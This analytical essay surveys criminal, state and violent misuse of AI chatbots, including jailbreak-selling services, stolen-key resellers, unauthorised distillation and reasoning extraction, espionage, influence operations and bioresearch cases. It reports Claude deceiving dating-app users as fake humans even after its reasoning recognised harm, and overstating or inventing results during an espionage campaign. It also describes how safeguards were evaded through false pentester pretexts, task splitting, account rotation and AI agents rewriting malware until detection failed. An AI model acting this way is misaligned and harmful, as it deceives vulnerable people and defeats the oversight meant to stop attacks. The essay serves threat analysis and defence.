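Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a security company's overview, describes a market where sellers offer monthly subscriptions and private customer support, and promise privacy. The products range from collections of prompts to stolen accounts and altered open-weight models. Much of the selling happens on the messaging service Telegram. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of the research group Open Measures says that people discover jailbreaks on the forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram.

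Kriminal.ai has an ordinary public website, with a free plan and four paid plans costing from $12.99 to $99 a month. Its operators advertised it on a crime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes what researchers at a security company found in the code that the site sends to visitors' browsers. The code included a list of the operators' suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators topped up their credit. xAI's Grok was listed as the main engine for all chats. The site also offered Claude for long documents, though the code didn't show how the operators had obtained it.

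The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked. ThreatDown treats this as weaker evidence than the code, since operators can make a chatbot give any name. Customers therefore seem to be paying for Grok with a standing instruction to ignore its limits.

Kriminal's website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if both figures are true, that is only about eight messages per user, which suggests that many people tried the service and left.

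ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because its web host, payment company and model suppliers each see only part of the business. That is a fair point about the host and the payment company, but xAI could presumably interrupt most of the service by closing the operators' accounts. The operators would then have to open new accounts or switch to another model, which would take time and might drive away customers.

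Luciferus, an uncensored AI product, appeared on the hacking forum Exploit in August 2026. Its seller claimed that it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos could not confirm this and suspected, with low confidence, that the product was based on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). Monthly plans were $35, $55 and $75 in the forum advertisement, and $22, $34.75 and $47.14 on the product's own website.

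Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and received source code. The researchers didn't run the code, so their test doesn't show whether it works. Markovic explains that a seller might prefer this kind of product because a provider can patch a jailbreak but not a model that somebody else is running without safeguards.

On March 31, 2026, a third seller, who uses the name Trim, posted a free tutorial on jailbreaking Claude to a Russian-language forum. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), citing research by Cato Networks, reports that by June 21 Trim was offering a commercial product that used jailbroken Claude to look for weaknesses in websites. "Pentest" is short for penetration test, an attack that a system's owner has authorised, but calling the product a pentest platform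 doesn't prevent customers from using it without authorisation.

Trim's free tutorial may have worked as an advertisement, because it reached the same audience that Trim later tried to sell to, so it is weaker evidence against a profit motive than free publication usually is. Trim also offered free access to the first 50 testers and named partners for making money from the tool. These steps suggest that Trim intended to profit, but they don't show that anyone paid. Trim claimed to have bought a Claude key from a Telegram reseller for $4, so starting the business apparently cost very little.

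### What the buyers are really getting

Few of these products seem to run on a model that the sellers made. The first systematic study of the market, *Malla* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), used data from 2023. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), it covered 212 services that relied on only eight underlying systems. Lin and colleagues got malicious code, scam emails and fake websites from services they tried, so at least some worked. But the models and their safeguards have changed a great deal since then.

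Newer evidence supports this, though it comes from individual products. Cato Networks traced two tools sold on hacking forums to models from xAI and Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. Both were versions of WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot that its original developer shut down in 2023. The researchers told The Record that the new versions were adapted from existing models. Rapid7 also found that later products kept the WormGPT name but none of the original code.

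In 2024, people who claimed to have developed a much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted on a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They complained about their press coverage and said anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues do not name the chatbot.

A buyer who pays for a secret criminal model and gets Grok may not mind as long as it answers, but other buyers fare much worse. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

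This group made money without getting past Claude's safeguards at all. A fraudulent seller doesn't need a bypass, only customers who believe in one.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many sellers are frauds. Rapid7 describes many services as short-lived, deceptive or opportunistic, and some of the smaller ones as the scam of the month, but gives no number. Publicity makes counting harder. A widely discussed screen recording of Xanthorox, another criminal AI service, was an advertising stunt, according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*. Security companies, whose own sales benefit from fear of such chatbots, added to the product's mystique with alarmed descriptions on their blogs.

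Most criminal AI products are probably existing models sold under new names, and an unknown but substantial share are scams. The trade in stolen access to mainstream models may matter more. Sophos has seen sellers offer keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through shared accounts and brokers, and these keys give buyers a better model than most criminal brands do.

### What a repair costs the seller

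Sellers care how long a bypass lasts because they need time to recover the cost of developing it. Suppose a seller puts $6,000 worth of labour into one and finds 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. That brings in $2,000 a month, so the seller needs three months to break even. If the provider fixes the weakness after one month and the subscribers leave, the seller loses $4,000. To break even in that month, the seller would have needed 300 subscribers at $20 or 100 at $60.

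The seller could also look for a replacement bypass, but whether that makes sense depends on what each one costs. The table continues the example over a year, ignoring the cost of running the model and assuming that no subscribers leave while the seller is finding a replacement.

| What happens (invented figures) | Income | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider never repairs the weakness | $24,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 profit |
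| The provider repairs it after a month and the seller gives up | $2,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 loss |
| The provider repairs it every month and each replacement costs $500 | $24,000 | $11,500 | $12,500 profit |
| The provider repairs it every month and each replacement costs $2,000 | $24,000 | $28,000 | $4,000 loss |

In the last row, the seller never recovers the first month's loss because each month's income is spent on the next bypass. To drive this seller out, a provider only has to make replacement bypasses cost more than the subscribers bring in, not make jailbreaking impossible.

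Working jailbreaks may last less than a month. Hughes and colleagues found that from late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. By comparison, some families of prompts circulated for eight or nine months in 2023, although a prompt can circulate long after it stops working.

Frequent repairs do less damage to a seller who spent almost nothing. Trim's key cost $4, and a seller can copy a published jailbreak for free. But anyone else can copy it too, so competitors keep the price down and some customers will realise they don't need the seller. Subscriptions paid in advance also create a temptation, because if the bypass fails in the first week, the seller in the example can keep the $2,000 and reopen under another name.

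Other sellers protect themselves by using more than one model. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Many were virologists, and some of their work could have made viruses more dangerous. Refusals annoyed these customers, so the developer sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The operator came back to keep its customers, who wanted help with their research.

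A seller can avoid repairs by using an open-weight model, as Luciferus probably does. But Hughes and colleagues describe the open models that forum users turned to as generally slower and much less useful than the leading ones. Open models also don't improve unless somebody replaces them. ReliaQuest, another security company, found that most criminals consider abusing an existing model far more realistic than building one.

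### Extortion in a few hours

Someone who steals data and demands a ransom has less reason to worry about repairs. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. These groups used Claude to find ways into companies' systems, work out how unfamiliar systems were set up, and write the programs that copied the data out.

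The speed of the attacks is the most relevant detail. In one breach of a software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they started with one stolen login token and fully controlled the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted some of it on a public website to press for a ransom. If Anthropic had closed the account the next morning, it would have stopped further attacks but not recovered the data.

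Some of the affiliates didn't need to buy access to Claude because they stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key, or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense while appearing in the provider's records as the owner.

One of the attackers also claimed to have received HackerOne bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. Anthropic reports this claim but doesn't say that either company confirmed it. The attacker also appeared to collect other people's bounty reports to help plan attacks.

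If the claim is true, the companies had received a flaw report through the proper channel, which looks like excellent evidence of good intentions. But a tester who wants the flaw repaired would have reported it for less money, or none, and would not have stolen the data. This person used the bounty as another way to get paid by the same company. Companies could not easily buy such people off with larger bounties, because extortionists may expect far more from a ransom. Another group in Anthropic's report hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, at least 300 times as much as the larger bounty.

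The price of a bypass matters little to an extortionist. The seller in the invented example earns $2,000 a month and would take more than 60 years to make $1.5 million. An extortionist who expected even a small chance of a ransom that size could spend $6,000 on a bypass and use it only once.

It is less clear how much jailbreaking the affiliates had to do. Anthropic describes their thefts in detail but says little about how often Claude refused to help. They certainly broke the access limits, since they were using other people's keys. Many of their individual requests, such as asking how a company's login system works, could also have come from a legitimate engineer.

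### Scams made of harmless messages

Scammers may not need a jailbreak. A China-based company used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 fake personas on the apps, which chatted with at least 25,000 real people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Once users had used up an allowance, they had to buy coins to keep matching and chatting. The company also hired people for video calls and other tasks that Claude couldn't do, so that suspicious users could check that someone was there.

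Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the lie about human users. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, its reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but it continued.

Most of these messages would have been harmless on an app that told users they were talking to a machine, so a filter that looks for dangerous text will miss this kind of scam. The bank clerk and the fraudster who wanted the same message posed a similar problem, but the text in that case was itself deceptive, which gave the chatbot a reason to refuse.

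The dating apps also complicate the rule that fraudsters don't need a bypass to last. Each user's payments depended on the conversation continuing, so the company needed steady access, as a seller of subscriptions does. It got this by rotating accounts through resellers. A better rule is that a bypass has to last as long as the income does, which may be an afternoon for someone stealing a database or months for someone running fake romances.

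### What criminals tell each other

AI providers choose which misuse cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Cybercrime forums are a useful check because they also include failures. Hughes and colleagues selected 97,895 AI-related threads from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million forum and chat channel posts. The threads began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions.

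Hughes and colleagues found a lot of excitement about criminal chatbots but hardly any sign that the chatbots helped. People asked for free access, speculated about the future or showed off chatbots that would discuss crime. Many reviewers found the products not particularly useful, and others reported that the code didn't work without an expert's guidance. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had used these tools to learn hacking or make working software. When one user posted a method for using a chatbot to hide malware, another replied that malware like this would give security analysts very little work.

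Ordinary chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. The positive accounts were mostly about legitimate jobs and hobby projects. Beginners who wanted to commit a crime could still more easily download a program that someone else had written and tested. AI had made more difference in businesses that were already automated, such as the dating apps, search result manipulation, fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

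Hughes and colleagues therefore conclude, a little reluctantly, that safeguards have been working, at least in making large-scale criminal use harder for beginners. They also cite an earlier analysis of 160 forum threads that found very little successful use of criminal chatbots.

One objection is that successful criminals have reason to keep quiet, because someone who has found a profitable use for Claude gains nothing by telling competitors. Hughes and colleagues accept this but reply that forums are full of people selling tools and lessons, who would have advertised any real gains. The reply is persuasive for beginners, who need to learn from somebody, but weaker for small, experienced groups, which may not need to discuss their methods on a forum.

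The forum study and Anthropic's report conflict less than they seem to. Hughes and colleagues chose to study the everyday underground and left out organised crime groups and states. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before these cases, so its suspected affiliates may be the sort of experienced people who would benefit, according to the forum study. Anthropic goes further and argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases show small groups doing work that used to take a large team, but they provide less evidence on whether a complete beginner could do it.

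Anthropic's cases are also more recent. They run from December 2025 to August 2026, almost entirely after the main forum sample ends, and models improved a lot in between. When Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to July 2026, they saw discussion of Claude rise rapidly early in the year. The disappointments of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what criminals can do now.

### Copying a competitor's model

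Some companies break safeguards for money by sending a competitor's model huge numbers of requests and training their own model on the answers. This practice, called distillation, is legitimate when the model's owner agrees. Anthropic reports unauthorised campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese AI labs, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts because the company doesn't offer its models in China. It gives these figures for five of them, and the daily averages are calculated from those figures.

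| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

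Anthropic is both the investigator and a competitor harmed by the attacks, and outsiders can't check its attributions. OpenAI and Google have also publicised distillation attacks, which makes it more credible that such attacks happen but doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

The labs mostly wanted ordinary help with programming, data analysis and long tasks, which Claude would normally give to a paying customer. In making those requests, they were getting around limits on access, not jailbreaking the model. But they also wanted the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which is valuable for training and which Anthropic withholds or summarises. A prompt that makes Claude reveal this reasoning fits the definition of a jailbreak, even though nobody could use the text to hurt anyone.

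One lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A hobbyist might enjoy inventing a few such techniques, but testing thousands to find ones to use at scale makes sense only for someone who wants a large amount of output.

The motive is commercial by the same test as before. These labs wanted a better model at a lower cost, and would have had little reason to run thousands of fake accounts if a copied model gave them no advantage over competitors. National prestige may also matter to some of them, but Anthropic's evidence concerns what the companies did and isn't enough to show whether it does.

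Other people were harmed too. The networks that supplied the accounts often used stolen keys, and the keys' owners could get the bill. Moonshot also sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. It passed on almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. The customers had no way of knowing that another company was receiving their data, which in some cases included working passwords.

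Moonshot was selling a competitor's model under its own name, much as Kriminal did. According to Anthropic, MiniMax, another Chinese lab, used a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's own, apparently to collect customers' conversations for training. Such a reseller could charge less than it paid for access, because the conversations were also valuable.

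Copying a model requires a bypass that keeps working while the lab collects millions of answers, which gives the provider a chance to stop it. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards in that area, but eventually gave up. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because, Anthropic says, they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu was trying to save money, so it chose easier targets, whereas someone who jailbreaks for fun might have preferred Fable because it was harder.

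## Intent to harm: state operations, political attacks and violence

Someone who attacks a company out of hatred wants it to suffer, and a ransom would only be a bonus. They will carry on even after learning that the company has no money, when an extortionist would look for another victim. The dismissed bank employee has this motive, and so, in different ways, do spies, political hackers and people planning a murder.

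A person acts from intent to harm when damage to others is the purpose, or when someone has ordered the damage as a means to a purpose. The second case includes people who feel nothing about their victims. An intelligence officer may break into a foreign ministry's email only for the salary and would quit without it, but the state would then give the job to someone else, even if the operation never earned any money. When people act under orders, it therefore makes more sense to apply the subtraction test to whoever gives the orders.

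Espionage fits the definition of intent to harm less neatly than sabotage does, since spies want information and usually prefer that the victim never notices. A state that steals an enemy's war plans does intend harm, because the plans are useful mainly for beating that enemy, whereas a fraudster would be just as happy with the money if nobody had lost it. But a state that steals a drone design so its own factories can copy it has a motive closer to that of the labs that copied Claude.

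State operatives, political attackers and people who want to hurt someone for personal reasons would stop for different reasons. State operatives stop when their orders change. Political attackers may stop if their opponents give in or lose power. Someone who wants to hurt a classmate may have no demand anyone could meet.

### Work for a state

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is Chinese and state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

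People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as exploiting a weakness or taking data. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example are paired, and likewise the longest, people did only 3 to 5 percent of the work by time. Anthropic estimates that people contributed more across the whole campaign, 10 to 20 percent of the effort, perhaps because they also had to set it up.

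To get past Claude's safeguards, the group's operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, much as criminals pose as researchers. They also divided the work into tasks that looked routine. The deception lasted long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led to its discovery. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. This slowed the group down because the operators had to check everything.

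A year later, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator, GTG-20006, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Public reporting links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, military bodies and think tanks. The operator copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. To reach travellers connected with Ukraine, the operator also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi.

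Here too, a person set the direction and mostly adjusted the automated workflows, while AI researched targets, ran the deceptive emails and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product recognised one of the operator's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product missed it. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise a spy's tools, but at least in theory, they lose that advantage when the spy can replace the tools automatically.

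Many of the other state cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve governments watching their own citizens or critics abroad. Much of this was office work, such as writing daily briefings in an official template. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that governments were watching the same people as before but spending less to do it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). If so, these governments already had the motive, and AI mainly let them act on it with fewer staff.

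Only some of these users had to get past a refusal, even when they wanted similar things. Claude refused to write one Chinese user's weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In a related case, it complied across many sessions. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on other Iranians, but the user had more success with smaller, harmless-looking ones. Nearly all of these users did get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, because Claude isn't offered in China or Iran.

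Someone who works for a state may not share its purpose. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. If the consultant would have built a payroll system for the same fee, the motive was money and only the client wanted the surveillance. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates, and one member was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, but a student might have joined mainly for the experience.

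### Political causes

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The campaign lasted a month and ran entirely on stolen API keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14 of them. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

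The hacker then built a search engine that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of records from older breaches, including national health identifiers. Visitors to the hacker's dark-web pages could search by name for people connected with a particular political movement. Anthropic doesn't name the movement or quote the hacker's reasons, so the search engine is the best evidence of motive. Its most obvious use is to frighten or harass the people listed in it, and someone who only wanted money could have sold the data. The hacker also put encrypted archives of victims' files on a leak site, as extortionists do, but Anthropic reports no ransom demand.

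A hacktivist, or hacker with political aims, may be as sincere as someone who objects to refusals, but the hacktivist's principle has nothing to do with chatbots. If Claude had answered every request, this hacker would still have wanted to expose the same people, while an objector would have had nothing left to fight. Objectors need no victim and may publish a working jailbreak, whereas a hacktivist has good reason to keep it secret until the attack is over. A provider could satisfy some objectors by loosening its rules, but that would only make the hacktivist's attack easier.

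Political attackers can also use a model to deceive the public. Anthropic's report covers nine influence operations, which the company defines as efforts to manipulate public debate, typically while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. It doesn't sort the operations by motive, so the likely motives below are inferences from its descriptions of the people involved.

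| Operation | Who ran it | Likely motive | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking media coordinator | State service | 4 |
| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Four people supplying the outlets | State service, perhaps pay | Not rated |
| Propaganda plans in several languages | Three Iranian state institutions | State service | 3 |
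| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Someone linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | State service | 3 |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | People linked to an exiled opposition group | Political cause | 2 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | One person, with no proven tie to the party it favoured | Political cause or pay | 3 |
| About 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency | Money | 2 |
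| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | Money | 2 |
| Batches of posts about Kenyan politics | Someone who also promoted shops | Probably money | 1 |

At least two of the nine were businesses, and the Kenyan one probably was too. The French agency rewrote the same stories with opposite slants for different audiences and changed sides according to who was paying. The Kenyan operator used one template for both politics and retail brands. Their customers may have had political motives, but the people using Claude would presumably have taken ordinary advertising work just as readily.

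The exiled opposition group looks more committed. It had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know Claude was writing. The group also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories, which could endanger them if the Iranian authorities obtained the files. Yet the group presumably hoped to win these people over. Many influence operations fit intent to harm only loosely because the operators deceive their audience in order to persuade it.

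Claude stopped some of the worst requests. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted stories naming real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a dossier as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording. But much of the work was news articles and social media posts, which a model will normally write for anyone. Most of the content attracted little or no genuine attention, partly because Anthropic closed some accounts early. State broadcasters reached the largest real audiences, which they already had before they used Claude.

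### People who asked a chatbot before an attack

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army master sergeant, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself. The day before he rented the truck, he had asked ChatGPT a series of questions about obtaining and using explosives, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had replied with information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. On that account, he got answers without having to get past a safeguard.

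The experts the Las Vegas Review-Journal consulted disagreed about how worrying this was. If a search engine would have given him the same information, ChatGPT probably saved him time but didn't make the attack possible. His questions also show what he was preparing, but not his motive.

Less is known about the chatbot's part in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025. Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, died in the explosion and injured several other people. Records from an AI chat application show that he had researched explosives in January, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) notes that officials did not name the application. They also did not say whether it had refused him at first.

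The Justice Department attributes the attack to Bartkus's belief that people should not be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. This is a cause of a kind, but no clinic or government could have met its demands. Prosecutors also alleged that another man who shared these views sent Bartkus large quantities of a chemical used in explosives and spent two weeks at his house, where the two ran experiments. If the allegation is true, Bartkus had physical help that a chatbot could not have provided.

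ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at school in May 2025. It also reports that the family of a child critically wounded in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role. Florida's attorney general expanded an investigation of OpenAI after a deadly shooting at Florida State University, according to a news report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. The suspected gunman had allegedly discussed plans for the attack with ChatGPT.

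In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager they suspected of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an analysis by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, opens with this case. ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. That is few compared with the number of people who use chatbots, but the count excludes undiscovered plots and attackers who had no ideology.

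An attacker who consulted a chatbot may not have had to jailbreak it, and tests suggest that many people wouldn't need to. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The ten chatbots gave practical help about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence in only 12 percent of cases, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97 percent of responses, while Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent.

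A later test by Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, produced a lower figure. Its researchers sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and 32 percent of the requests got information the researchers considered usable, according to the German broadcaster DW. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the testers used different requests and standards. Neither group of testers followed anyone who tried to carry out the advice. But both tests suggest that a violent person who meets a refusal could often try another chatbot instead of looking for a jailbreak.

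Getting past a refusal may not take much expertise either. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that government investigators posing as ordinary users obtained attack plans from four chatbots in less than half a day. Providers that search for jailbreak attempts will therefore miss some of the most dangerous users. The Finnish teenager's months of planning might have been easier to spot than any single request.

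Requests can also suggest an intent to harm that the person doesn't have. The Conway Daily Sun's *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) concerns a police raid on the home of a "doomsday prepper", which forced the evacuation of 80 properties. Someone who expects society to collapse may want a weapon without a victim in mind. That person would still endanger the neighbours, but with a different motive from someone planning to attack a school.

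### Sexual images of real people and of children

People who make sexual images of someone without consent may do it for gratification, to humiliate the person, or to sell the images or threaten to publish them. Only those who want to humiliate the victim are aiming to cause suffering. Someone seeking gratification may know that the images would distress the victim and, like a fraudster, not care.

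Two questions help to separate these motives. The first is whether an image of an invented adult would do just as well. If only a former partner or a particular classmate will do, the victim's identity is part of what the maker wants. The second is whether the maker would be content if nobody else ever saw the image. Someone seeking gratification might be, but someone who wants to humiliate a former partner needs the partner or other people to see it.

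The images alone seldom show why someone made them. Microsoft alleged, for example, that four of the people using Storm-2139's stolen access made sexual images of celebrities, but the allegation doesn't explain what they wanted from it. A teenager who makes such an image of a classmate may insist that it was a joke, but if the image gets around the school, the classmate suffers the same humiliation either way.

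A person's motive for trying to generate sexual images of children matters to the police and to anyone trying to prevent further abuse, but it gives a provider no reason to make an exception. A child can't agree to appear in such an image, so adults' freedom to read and look at what they like doesn't extend to it. Even an image meant to stay private can leak and affect the child for years. Images of invented children can cause harm too, since abusers can use them to persuade real children that abuse is normal, and investigators may waste time searching for a victim who doesn't exist.

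The large providers forbid these images, so their users need a jailbreak or somebody else's access to make them. People need neither if they run an open-weight image model on their own computer or use an app made to undress people in photographs. Better refusals by a large provider won't stop them, so much of the prevention falls to app stores, schools, the police and the websites where people share the images.

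### Biology and the question of capability

Providers worry most about biological weapons, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used a chatbot intending to make one. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of research that could have supported such weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

One was a customer of the reseller platform for virologists that Anthropic investigated in May 2026. The customer wanted help applying for a grant for work that could make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filter blocked all these requests, though Claude later helped edit some of the project's research papers.

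Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given limited and mostly clerical help. In a third case, someone using resold access had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for a project on how viruses related to smallpox disable the body's defences. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

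The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, and the filters hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge new compounds that might become either painkillers or poisons. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That looks suspicious, but scientists may also be vague to protect unpublished work from rivals.

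All five researchers got around Anthropic's limits on where people may use Claude. Wanting to finish a grant application or analyse data would explain this just as well as a hostile purpose would. "It's an incredibly nuanced situation," Klein told The New York Times, as quoted by The Next Web. He said Anthropic didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

The researchers may not know either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An investigator who asked about their motives would have heard honest, reassuring answers and learned almost nothing about the programme's purpose. As with the intelligence officer, the important motive belonged to the people giving the orders.

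The main reason to think lone attackers are unlikely to succeed with such weapons is that very few people have both the wish and the ability. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in a country want to start a deadly epidemic and one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. The real overlap could be even smaller, because years of scientific training tend to give people careers they don't want to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd.

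The worry is that an AI model could supply the missing skill. If it raised the share of capable people to one in 100, the expected number in the example would rise from 0.1 to ten, even if nobody became more violent. Careers and colleagues would also offer less protection, because people could become capable without having either.

A model can provide knowledge, but it can't deliver materials, and someone who follows its instructions can still fail. In northern Yemen, a group with experience of weapons hardware used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and its test launch appears to have failed. Members of the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

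Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. She found that both main factions used AI for weapons, tactics and security, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told her, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that when one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches, 18 died in training and only eight made the jump.

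Juelich found that Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members said the group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. This fits a theory that Broekaert and Clarke discuss in an essay on the limits of alarm about AI and Islamic State. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to obtain and simple to use. A chatbot meets that description, unlike a biological laboratory.

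Anthropic says its 2025 tests clearly showed that its models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It can no longer say this of today's models, so it put stronger restrictions on Claude Fable 5 as a precaution. It still does not regard its five cases as evidence that a biological threat is imminent.

Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, is more worried, citing tests in which biosecurity experts obtained detailed suggestions from public chatbots for acquiring, assembling and releasing pathogens. These tests are good evidence of what the chatbots will write but weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with it, because an expert knows which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

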